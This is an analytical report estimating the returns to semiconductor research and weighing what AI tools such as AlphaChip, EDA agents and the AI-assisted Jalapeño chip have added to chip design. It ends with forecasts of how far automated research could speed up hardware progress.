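Progress slowed after 2008 partly because research spending grew more slowly. If *r* had stayed at 7.1, spending growth of 5.4% would have raised FLOP per dollar by 38% a year. It actually rose by 23% a year, so the returns to research spending also fell.

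Davidson chose the GPU figure, 5.2, as his best estimate of current returns, and he rounds it to about 5 in his summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He calls the numbers in this part of his work "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The first three rows are based on FLOP per dollar in only 1970, 2008 and 2018.

The GPU row has more data on performance, but it uses FP32 speed on ordinary cores, which leaves out matrix units. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained 41% a year in FP16 speed per dollar, a continuous rate of 34%, which would raise *r* to 6.4. Prices also affect the result, because if Nvidia raises its profit margin, FLOP per dollar falls and research appears to have achieved less.

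A bigger problem is that the GPU row compares the progress of one kind of chip with the research of the whole semiconductor industry. Nvidia's own research spending grew by about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing 28% by 14% gives an *r* of 2 instead of 5.2. Even 2 overstates what Nvidia's own research achieved, because its suppliers' work also made GPUs better. The value of *r* therefore depends heavily on which research a study counts. Davidson notes the same problem and suggests that spending on AI chip design matters more over short periods, while the wider industry, or even materials science as a whole, matters more over long ones.

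Later models use his estimate without new measurements. *GATE* takes its central value of 5.2 and its range of 4.3 to 7.1 from Davidson. It then allows one of the two parameters behind the estimate to be ten times higher or lower, which corresponds to returns from about 0.5 to 52.

### The 2025 estimate for chip technology

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, adapted the figure to a narrower question: how much would chips improve if only the thinking behind them increased? In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) they define "chip technology" as all the cognitive research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Their estimate has four steps:

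1. Past data give an *r* of about 5 for all research inputs together, including laboratories and equipment.
2. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, doubling it alone gives an *r* of about 3.
3. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI models, which might double *r* to about 6.
4. Returns fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, which might bring *r* down to about 4.

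They reduce it further, by an unstated amount, because some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits. They still expect *r* to be "comfortably above 1". If *r* is above 1, progress would accelerate once AI systems did all of this research. They put the chance of this at very roughly 65%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

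The third step concerns the value of better chips to AI developers, which doesn't affect how fast the chips are. The estimate for chip performance alone is therefore 3, or about 2 after the reduction in the fourth step.

The second step is probably also too generous for large increases in effort. Multiplying by 60% assumes that researchers can always make up for a lack of equipment to the same degree. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) used American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The estimate was 0.7 to 0.8, while the 60% rule implies 1. When the elasticity is below 1, each additional researcher contributes less and less unless the equipment grows too. A team with many new ideas for transistors still has to make test wafers to find out which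 ones work. *GATE* uses an exponent of 0.14 for human research effort instead of 0.4, which lowers its *r* from 5.2 to 1.8.

Newer work is mostly about what would follow from such returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one research field helps another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that models of this kind make runaway growth look easier than it is because they neglect how long each round of improvement takes. That delay matters for chips because hardware gains typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). This work doesn't change the historical estimate of *r*, but the delays make *r* a poor guide to how soon a gain would arrive.

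### Who does the research

Only a small part of the industry's research spending has gone into designing AI chips. When Davidson collected his data, semiconductor companies spent about $70 billion a year on research. Nvidia's share in 2021 was about $4 billion, or 6%, including work on graphics cards for games. Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on research aimed at AI chips was a few billion dollars a year.

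Research spending grew at very different rates across the steps of making a chip. Between 2016 and 2021, Nvidia's spending, which funded new architectures, rose about 2.6-fold. ASML's, which funded the development of machines that print finer features, rose about 2.3-fold. TSMC's, which funded new nodes and packaging, grew by only 4% to 5% a year, but its spending on factories and equipment grew much faster. A foundry also learns by running its factories and tracing the causes of faulty chips, so its research budget probably understates the effort behind a new node.

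These figures predate most of the AI boom. Nvidia and its rivals have since had the money and a strong reason to expand their design teams, so the share going to AI chips has probably risen.

### Separate returns for density and design

We can roughly estimate *r* for density and design separately by combining the spending figures with the gains from earlier sections. In the table, we use the whole industry's research as the effort behind density and Nvidia's as the effort behind design. We measure design by operations per transistor per cycle. For the two later periods, we assume that research spending kept growing at 5% a year in the industry and 19% a year at Nvidia. The ranges for design run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, with FP32 as the starting point for the K20X.

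| Factor and period | Doublings of performance | Doublings of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, K20X to H100 (2012–2022) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Logic density, TSMC's N7 to A14 (2018–2028, planned) | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Design, K20X to H100 (2012–2022) | 3.2 to 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Design, A100 to Rubin (2020–2026) | 0.3 to 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

In both periods, each doubling of research effort raised density more than it raised operations per transistor, but doubling effort costs far more for the whole industry than for Nvidia. If spending has grown steadily, cumulative spending is about equal to yearly spending divided by its growth rate. That gives about $1,300 billion for the industry and $29 billion for Nvidia in 2021. At the returns of 2012 to 2022, doubling density would cost about $260 billion, while doubling operations per transistor would cost $11 to $16 billion.

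The difference is real, but these figures overstate it. The industry's $260 billion would also improve phones, cars and memory chips, and much of the $70 billion a year is unrelated to density. Nvidia's budget, meanwhile, leaves out research by universities, EDA firms and rival chip designers whose ideas Nvidia could use.

The returns are also averages over a period, but a research manager needs to know the return on the next dollar. Much of design's gain between the K20X and the H100 came from introducing matrix units and shorter number formats. At the later 8-bit return of 0.9, doubling operations per transistor would cost about $35 billion, two to three times as much as before. If Nvidia's research budget grew by more than 19% a year after 2021, the return was even lower. The 16-bit return of 0.2 is too pessimistic, because Nvidia's engineers were by then concentrating on shorter formats.

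### A long bet and a short one

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography shows why research on transistor density is so expensive. ASML and its partners spent decades and billions of euros on it before factories used it in volume. The machines had to work as a whole before any chip maker could benefit, so most of the money was at risk until they did.

Google, by contrast, had its first TPU working in its data centres little more than a year after starting the project. Nvidia's first matrix units also raised operations per transistor per cycle roughly fourfold without a new process node. A designer can test such an idea in simulation, build it into the next product and drop it if it fails.

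But the time spent on the TPU project doesn't include much of the research it relied on. Researchers proposed the systolic array, the design used in a TPU's matrix unit, in the late 1970s. Few customers needed one until neural networks became useful, and a large array was practical only because foundries had spent decades shrinking transistors. And extreme-ultraviolet machines have helped to make many kinds of chip, with further benefits from each node that uses them.

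The benefit of research at one step therefore depends on progress at the others. For instance, smaller transistors speed up a language model more if the chip's memory also gets faster. An estimate of *r* for the whole industry includes such effects because work on transistors, memory and design grew together. A company or government that doubled the effort at only one step should expect lower returns than the industry got in the past, unless that step was limiting the others.

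## What AI has achieved in chip design so far

AI systems already do part of the research work behind new chips. They place blocks on a die, shrink arithmetic circuits, write and check RTL code, and help compute the patterns that factories print. Some researchers have published their results in enough detail for others to test. Most of the newer and larger claims come from companies that sell design tools or use the chips themselves, and outsiders can check few of these claims.

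In both groups, AI usually saves working hours or calendar time. Few results show a better finished chip, and those improvements are small compared with the gains from matrix units or a node shrink.

### AlphaChip and the placement of macros

The best-known experiment concerns floorplanning, an early step of physical design in which engineers decide where on the die to put the macros. Macros are large ready-made blocks, often memories, and placing them well keeps the wires short.

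In 2021 a team at Google published a method in *Nature* for placing macros by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The program, which Google later named AlphaChip, divides the die into a grid and places one macro at a time. Conventional software then positions the small logic cells in clusters and estimates the layout's quality from its wire length, density and congestion (how crowded the wiring is). Because the score arrives only after the last macro, the program learns little from each attempt. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this low sample efficiency as a weakness.

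Google's team reported in *Nature* that its method produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts in power, speed and area. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google has used the method on production chips, including its TPUs and Axion processors, and says it saved thousands of hours of human work on each new TPU generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman". But the comparison in the *Nature* paper used estimates that design software made before the final wiring. It did not compare a manufactured TPU with the same TPU laid out by other means.

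Outside researchers soon had trouble reproducing the result, because Google had not released all of the data and code. In a 2022 study, researchers at Google claimed that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that improve the design, did better than the AI method when properly set up. A team led by Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng at the University of California, San Diego reached a similar conclusion in 2023, and the chip designer Igor Markov published a critical review of the evidence. The lead researchers on the *Nature* paper replied that the comparison was not like for like, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

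In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended Google's program. They objected that the San Diego team had not pre-trained it on other chips, had used too little computing power, may have stopped training too early, and had tested on 45- and 12-nanometre processes, although Google's chips used a 7-nanometre process. They also noted that the team's work had not passed peer review.

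### The replication with Google's own model

The San Diego team then repeated the tests with these objections in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, since extended, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) started from the model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024. They allowed twice the recommended number of training rounds and added 7-nanometre designs. They tested three open-source designs on three processes, or nine cases, and took each layout through final wiring with commercial software, but none was manufactured.

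The table shows one of the larger designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, on a 45-nanometre process. The clock rates follow from how late the slowest signal arrives. For computing effort, one GPU counts as ten CPUs, as in the *Nature* paper.

| Placement by | Total wire (m) | Power (W) | Highest clock (MHz) | Computing effort (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 47.8 | 4.82 | 664 | 19,068 |
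| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 | 4.57 | 654 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4.51 | 654 | 896 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 4.43 | 693 | 3 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4.47 | 716 | under 12 hours of work |

Google was right that pre-training matters. It cut the wire length by 31% here, and AlphaChip never trained successfully on one of the 7-nanometre designs without it. But even with pre-training, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a better estimated score in six, with a small fraction of the computing. AlphaChip did better than annealing on timing in six cases according to the paper's text, or five according to its table. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs, and the two were about equal on the smallest design, Ariane.

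Part of the problem is that the program learns from an estimated score, which can improve without the chip improving. Among 30 good layouts of the same design, this score had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the final power and only 0.05 with the worst delay, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

The replication does not refute all of Google's case. The only Google design open to outsiders is a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. The replication reached a better estimated score on it than Google's own published run, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues had set up the program correctly. Annealing scored slightly better than both. The public files lack the timing data needed to work out final speed and power. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer AlphaChip option that hands part of the job to another placement program, because they wanted to test the original claim. AlphaChip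 may therefore work better on TPU blocks, with Google's engineers and data, than on public designs, but Google has not published the evidence that would show this.

For the speed of AI chips, the size of the differences between layouts matters more than which method won. Over the nine cases, AlphaChip's layouts used between 1% less and 6% more power than the human ones. In one case the commercial tool's layout used 34% less wire than AlphaChip's but only 5% less power, because most of a chip's power is not used in the wires. Even a much better way to place macros would probably change the finished chip by only a few percent. The remaining benefit is saving labour, but reports differ on how long floorplanning takes people. The founders of AlphaChip say it cut the work from months to hours, while the experts in the San Diego study needed less than 12 hours per design. A TPU block may well be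 harder, and the months may include many rounds of changes by other teams, but the founders' claim is not detailed enough to tell which explains the gap.

Newer methods, such as the one in the 2026 paper on expert-level placement, try to learn from layouts by human experts rather than relying only on a crude score. The paper's title still treats expert quality as a goal. Cheng and colleagues add that many papers since 2021 tested their methods only on old contest designs and did not report final power, speed or area.

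### Smaller arithmetic circuits

Reinforcement learning has had a clearer success in designing adders. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has to pass carries from the lowest bit up to the highest. It can do this through a tree of small cells, and there are an enormous number of possible trees, some faster and some smaller. In 2021 Nvidia researchers presented PrefixRL, a program that designs these trees by adding or removing one cell at a time. After each change, synthesis software builds the circuit and measures its area and delay, so the program learns from these measurements rather than from rough estimates.

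Nvidia reported that its best AI-designed 64-bit adder took up 25% less area than the one from a commercial EDA tool at the same speed. Training the AI took more than 32,000 GPU-hours. Nvidia also says that the H100's generation of chips contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. But their effect on the whole chip must be tiny. Even if each circuit had 5,000 transistors, a high estimate for an adder, together they would make up less than 0.1% of the H100's 80 billion.

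Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works on code instead. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google gave it the RTL code of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power use. Engineers had already optimized the circuit, but AlphaEvolve rewrote the code to remove unnecessary bits. Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming TPU.

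Google did not say how much area or power this saved. It acknowledged in its technical report that the synthesis software, which runs later in the design flow, had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Still, the result shows that a language model can find a correct improvement in code that experts had already worked on, and can do so earlier in the design flow than the usual tools.

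### Language models that write RTL

RTL is program code, so language models can write it much as they write software. Early tests involved writing small circuits, such as a counter, and models soon solved most of them. Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) therefore assembled *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a set of 783 tasks written by hardware engineers, which include debugging and verification. The best models of early 2025 got at most 34% of the code-writing tasks right on the first attempt. Their successors are far better programmers, so this score doesn't show what current models can do.

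In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had a program derive the logic of a complete processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The program took five hours and needed no RTL from engineers, which saved almost all of the labour of logic design. The manufactured chip ran the Linux operating system at about the speed of Intel's 80486SX, a processor from 1991, so it was about three decades behind the state of the art.

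RTL that passes its tests can still produce a poor circuit, because two pieces of RTL can behave identically but differ greatly in area, power and clock rate. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry, notes that a design which looks better after logic synthesis is often no better after placement and wiring, and that an agent may wait days to find out. Experiments that measure only whether the code works, or only the area after synthesis, therefore provide little evidence about the quality of the finished chip.

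### The EDA companies' agents

In 2026 the three companies that dominate EDA software all began to offer agents, which are language models that run the existing tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collected their claims and found that every speed-up figure came from the vendors or their customers. The table gives the main claims and one from Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company.

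| Company | Task | Claimed gain | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Reaching validated RTL | up to 50× faster | Its own tools without agents | Synopsys |
| Cadence | One loop of RTL checks | over 40× faster | A typical loop of five weeks | Not stated (use at Nvidia) |
| Siemens | Measuring a library of cells | over 10× faster | Not stated | Siemens |
| Cadence | Verification effort | about 10× less "in some areas" | Not stated | Its customer Altera |
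| Synopsys | Specification to verified RTL | 2×, in some cases 5× | A team's work of four to six months | Synopsys |
| Empyrean | One layout task | From four weeks to one | Not stated | Its chairman |
| Synopsys | Finding and fixing faults | 25% to 40% | Not stated | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | Writing RTL | 10% to 30% more productive | Not stated | Its customer Fujitsu |

Synopsys's 50× figure is for checking RTL, while its 2× figure is for the whole path from a written specification to verified code, so the two are consistent. The very large figures generally describe a single loop in which an agent removes the time spent waiting for a person. Tests already ran automatically, but a person had to read the failures, guess the cause and start the next round. Agents can do this at night and for many faults at once. The smaller figures are a better guide to how much labour a chip company would save.

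All of these gains save time or effort. Synopsys also claims that its agents test 20% more of a design's behaviour, which could mean fewer faults in the finished chip but doesn't make it faster. It says that its agents improve speed, power and area in physical design, but gives no figure to compare with the others.

Layout is harder for agents than RTL. A test of RTL gives a quick pass or fail, whereas a layout involves trade-offs among speed, power and area. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that a single run of a layout tool can take days to weeks. An agent that waits two days for each result gets only 15 attempts in a month, however fast the agent itself runs. Earlier kinds of AI have also been tuning the settings of layout tools since 2020, so agents have less left to improve.

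The companies rate their products by level of autonomy, but each defines its own levels. Cadence and Synopsys both claim to have reached level 5, the top of Cadence's scale. Cadence qualifies its claim as "bounded Level 5 in one domain", and Synopsys says that people will still approve the important steps. In every case, the older rule-based software determines whether the agent's proposal works. This makes the agents safer to use, since a wrong proposal usually fails a check, but it also limits an agent's accuracy to that of the tests it has to pass.

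### What AI did on OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most prominent company report is about Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained models but does not train them. OpenAI (2026) announced it with the chip company Broadcom in June and said it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The two companies believe this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge.

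At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Their timeline put the architecture concept in late 2024. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025.

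Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for such a chip. Jalapeño took about a year when also measured from concept. That would be a saving of a third to a half, which is large but smaller than comparing nine months with 24 suggests.

Shan and colleagues report that a revised version of the chip with about 25% more performance per watt was already in the factory in August 2026, and that production will increase gradually over 2027.

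OpenAI gives three reasons why Jalapeño was developed so quickly: its hardware and software engineers worked closely together, Broadcom knew how to turn a design into silicon, and AI models did part of the work. It doesn't say how much time each saved. Broadcom had spent a decade on packaging and on custom chips such as Google's TPUs, so the team didn't have to develop these parts from scratch. A small team with a clear purpose can also be quick without AI. Google's first TPU, a much simpler chip, took only a little over a year, long before language models could help. Nobody has developed Jalapeño without AI for comparison, so the time AI saved hasn't been measured.

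The AI's role is better documented. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that models explored ways to implement the design, shortened the rounds of measurement and verification, and optimized arithmetic circuits. Richard Ho, who leads the hardware team, described engineers who each start hundreds of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and area. Futurum Group quotes him as saying that the agents read the logs, look for the cause of a problem and adjust the tools' settings. According to Huxiu, the final checks still used standard EDA software.

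This work also improved the chip itself. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI made the matrix units 10% smaller and the vector units, which handle other arithmetic, 8% smaller. OpenAI said the circuits also became faster and used less power, but did not give the exact conditions. In its live coverage, ServeTheHome also reported a gain of "56 percent" over a human design for one 16-bit multiplier, but did not say whether this was in area, power or speed.

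Making matrix units 10% smaller lets designers fit 11% more of them into the same area. If we assume that matrix units fill 40% of the die, shrinking them by 10% would save 4% of the die. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "massive area reductions", according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. A 10% reduction is a good result for circuits that experts had already optimized, and it would be worth the effort on a chip made in large numbers. But it is much smaller than the fourfold gain in operations per transistor that the first matrix units brought.

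### How good Jalapeño is

OpenAI tested the Jalapeño chip against Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open models. At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, and it took 28% to 59% as long to return complete answers. The per-watt comparison uses rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for Nvidia's chips.

Most of this advantage probably comes from something other than AI in the design process. Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process and a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory than Blackwell. It reads 15.4 trillion bytes a second from memory, roughly three times as much per rated watt as Blackwell, and memory bandwidth often limits this kind of work. OpenAI's engineers also gave each group of cores a short path to its own part of the memory. These were architectural decisions, and OpenAI doesn't credit its models with them.

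Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison, because each of its dies has about the same area as Jalapeño's and comes from the same node.

| | Jalapeño (revised version) | One Rubin die |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 13,400 | 17,500 |
| Rated power (W) | 700 | 900 to 1,150 |
| Peak speed per watt (TFLOP/s) | 19 | 15 to 19 |

Jalapeño's peak speed is about a quarter lower than Rubin's per square millimetre and equal or somewhat better per watt. The two chips have different design goals, since Rubin also has to train models and OpenAI chose to limit Jalapeño's power. But the specifications contain no evidence that AI-assisted design gets much more arithmetic out of each transistor than Nvidia's engineers do.

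Jalapeño does better in delivered performance. Shan and colleagues found that it produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public results for Rubin, and about as many per dollar, even though the Rubin results used a technique for predicting several tokens at once that Jalapeño did not yet use. They watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests used single questions of fixed length, which are easier to tune for than real agents' long exchanges, and Rubin's software was still immature.

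The clearest measured gain from AI on Jalapeño came in its software, after the chip had been made. Kernels are the programs that carry out each part of a model on a chip. In tests on the actual chip, AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by OpenAI's experts. These figures don't apply to the whole model, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the experts spent on their versions. Still, a 50% to 80% speedup on part of the work is much larger than the area savings of 8% and 10% that OpenAI claims for the vector and matrix units. A kernel takes seconds or minutes to test, so an agent can try thousands of versions in the time a layout tool needs for one run.

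### Ricursive, Cognichip and the tool makers' next plans

Investors expect much more from AI in chip design than it has been shown to do so far. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence to design chips with AI. Huxiu reports that the company raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits the founders with using AI to design four generations of TPUs. AlphaChip's part in this can only have been placing some of the blocks, which is one of many steps in chip design. The claim comes from an interview with the founders and is published without a comparison with other methods.

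Cognichip, another young company, launched a system in September 2026 that it says can take a specification, compare architectures, write the RTL and verify it. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the company's claim that this reduces months of work to days. Cognichip's chief product officer says it has trained its models on more than ten million examples, some of them synthetic, but the company has not yet reported a measured gain over a stated baseline on a named chip.

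Synopsys and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that they would train a model to operate Synopsys's tools directly and revise designs for power, speed and area. Such a model could learn from the results of real layout runs, which most RTL experiments lacked. One obstacle, according to Huxiu, is that chip companies rather than tool makers own the records of what worked in past designs, including the results of manufactured chips.

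### AI in manufacturing research

Chip factories also use AI and heavy computing to develop and run their processes. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so a mask in the shape of the desired circuit would print rounded, distorted lines. Software therefore calculates a different shape that prints correctly. This takes enormous amounts of computing for a modern chip, and a new set of masks can take weeks.

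Nvidia's cuLitho software moves these calculations to GPUs. In 2023 Nvidia said the software made them 40 times as fast. In 2024 it said that TSMC was putting cuLitho into production, and that 350 H100 systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems. Most of this gain comes from faster hardware and better-suited algorithms. An added AI step, which produces a nearly correct mask for conventional software to refine, roughly doubled the speed again. The direct benefit is shorter computing time, which also makes it practical for factories to use more elaborate mask shapes that print more accurately. Nvidia gave no figure for any gain in density or yield.

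The best controlled experiment on process development comes from the equipment maker Lam Research. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik and colleagues (2023) simulated a common engineering task, adjusting the settings of a machine that etches holes with plasma. Each simulated test cost money, and the aim was to reach the target at the lowest total cost. People did better at the start, when they could use their knowledge of physics, but algorithms were better at the fine adjustment needed at the end. Experts who handed over to an algorithm at the right moment reached the target at half the cost of experts working alone.

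This is strong evidence about cost, because people and algorithms did the same task under the same rules. However, nobody made physical chips, and the target was fixed in advance. The experiment therefore shows how AI can reach a known goal with fewer test wafers, but doesn't show that it can find a better transistor. Results from factories are even scarcer, because companies keep data on defects and yield secret.

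### What selection and missing baselines hide

Companies usually publicize their best results, which can overstate how much AI typically helps. Synopsys's "up to 50×" is a maximum, and the company hasn't published a typical figure. OpenAI names two kinds of circuit that became smaller but doesn't say how many it tried. A complete account would also subtract the engineers' time and computing power used on failed attempts from the savings. Published results may also understate what AI has achieved, since a chip company with a large advantage from AI has good reason not to describe it.

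How good an AI tool looks can depend more on the baseline than on the example chosen. AlphaChip looked strong against the older methods in the *Nature* paper but weak against a commercial tool that uses a few CPU-hours. AlphaEvolve improved on the engineers' code, but the result was no better than what the synthesis software would have produced from that code. An AI search that uses thousands of GPU-hours should also be compared with a conventional search given the same computing budget and a human team given the same time. Few of the company reports describe such comparisons.

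A useful test would have one team design a block with the new agents and another design the same block, on the same process, with the best existing tools, then compare the final layouts and the resources each team used. The San Diego study did roughly this for one step of the design flow. For agents, customers are running their own trials. Huxiu describes a typical trial, in which fewer than ten engineers use a handful of licences for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to buy more. Many trials of the tools launched in 2026 will therefore not finish until 2027 or later, and the customers will own the results.

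## Where more research effort would raise performance most

AI has saved chip designers much time but has so far added little to the speed of their chips. Forecasters have mostly asked what would happen if AI systems did nearly all the research at the companies that design chips, run the factories and build the factories' machines. A company or government with a limited budget faces the narrower question of which kind of research to expand first.

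### The chip-technology feedback loop

AI developers can run more capable systems on better chips, and those systems could help design the next chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the chip-technology feedback loop. It covers only research and relies on existing factories. They treat building more factories as a separate loop, in which robots would mine the materials, construct the plants and run them. The two loops overlap slightly, because research on a manufacturing process can also increase the number of working chips an existing factory produces.

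The loops differ most in how long each round takes. Training a new AI model takes about three months, and building a chip factory takes years. Chip research falls in between. By one estimate, factories can start making a new design within weeks but need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. If the new chips are twice as fast, the average chip in use is then 1.5 times as fast as before. The 12-month estimate is based on how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled. Revenue also rises with prices, so the number of chips probably takes longer to double.

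Some improvements within the loop also take effect sooner than others. Nvidia can often send a new design to an existing factory, but ASML has to build an improved machine and install it before anyone can use it. Materials science can take even longer to affect a product. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect a company in a hurry to start with designs that don't require refitting a factory. They also expect AI to take over chip research later than software research, because chip engineers learn much of their craft from one another, their tasks are more varied, and many of their ideas need physical tests.

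They estimate that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold if chips approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit. These are estimates of how much improvement is physically possible, not how soon it could happen. TSMC's nodes improved power efficiency 4.2-fold over the last decade, and at that pace a 100-fold gain would take about 32 years. A faster gain would have to come largely from design.

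### Newer forecasts

The 2025 estimates of whether progress would accelerate gave only qualitative reasons and referred to forthcoming mathematical work, which appears to be *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors. The result still holds when there are tasks that AI can't do, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

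Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more cautious about the present. Their rough calculation suggests that AI's contribution to its own software research is growing but can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself. In their model, companies get more computing power by buying it. The model leaves out research that improves the chips, so the result is weak evidence about chip research either way.

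The boldest forecast about hardware comes from Chen (2026), a senior architect at the chip company Tenstorrent. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen expects development cycles to fall to as little as a third of their present length, with many projects taking six to nine months. In Chen's own experience, design problems that used to take weeks, or even three months, to fix now often take days. Chen names no chips and gives no measurements.

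### When factories and experiments set the pace

More thinking may not help much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for a factory. An engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung factory makes this objection in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of process steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only in high-volume production. Simulations don't capture all these interactions, so engineers have to make wafers, study the failures, change the settings and try again. At the leading edge, this trial and error has taken one to two years.

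The engineer guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the yearly growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, factories would have only 8% to 11% more capacity than they would without such AI. This estimate covers the number of chips, not their quality, but physical work also limits research on new nodes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that work requiring physical manipulation can't speed up without limit, however fast the researchers think.

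Intel's 18A node shows how long the physical part can take. Foundries describe a new node to chip designers in a process design kit, a package of models and rules for their software. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that the earliest versions of a kit come entirely from simulation, and later ones add measurements from test wafers. Intel's early customers had version 0.3 of the 18A kit in September 2022. Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024 and launched its own first 18A processors in January 2026, 40 months after customers had the early kit. This doesn't include the time spent on research before the kit.

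To see what faster thinking could change, suppose a research programme needs ten rounds of experiments, each with four months in the factory and two months of analysis and planning. It would take 60 months.

- If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, each round takes 4.2 months and the programme takes 42.
- If AI instead chooses better experiments, so that five rounds are enough, the programme takes 30 months.
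- If it does both, the programme takes 21 months.

Choosing better experiments therefore matters more here than thinking faster. Costs fell by half in Lam Research's simulated etching task, which suggests that such savings are possible. Real factories also run many experiments in parallel. The objection makes a sudden leap in node development unlikely, but a large gain over several years is still possible.

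This objection applies much less to chip design. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls design primarily an intellectual task and fabrication primarily a physical effort. Designers also have a good substitute for the finished chip in emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips. Wong and colleagues write that emulators can run a design about 1,000 times as fast as software simulation. Software teams can boot an operating system on the emulated design months before the first wafer arrives. The Samsung engineer knows of nothing comparable that can predict yield.

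### A four-part test

The value of more research on any step depends on four things:

- **Performance response:** how many times a chip's speed doubles when the thing being improved, such as density or bandwidth, doubles.
- **Research response:** the returns to research (*r*) on that thing.
- **Thinking share:** how much of the research is thinking rather than experiment.
- **Delay:** how long a result takes to reach a shipped chip.

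For a small increase in effort, the first three multiply:

**doublings of speed = performance response × research response × thinking share × doublings of effort**

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same rule to feedback loops. They multiply the responses at each step to get the loop's strength, so one weak response is enough to make the whole loop weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models a loop's delay separately from its strength, because a large improvement can still arrive late.

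The thinking share matters when the extra effort comes from AI systems, because they can't do physical work such as etching wafers. A government that pays for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers can set the thinking share to 1. Node research therefore looks like a better use of public money than of AI labour.

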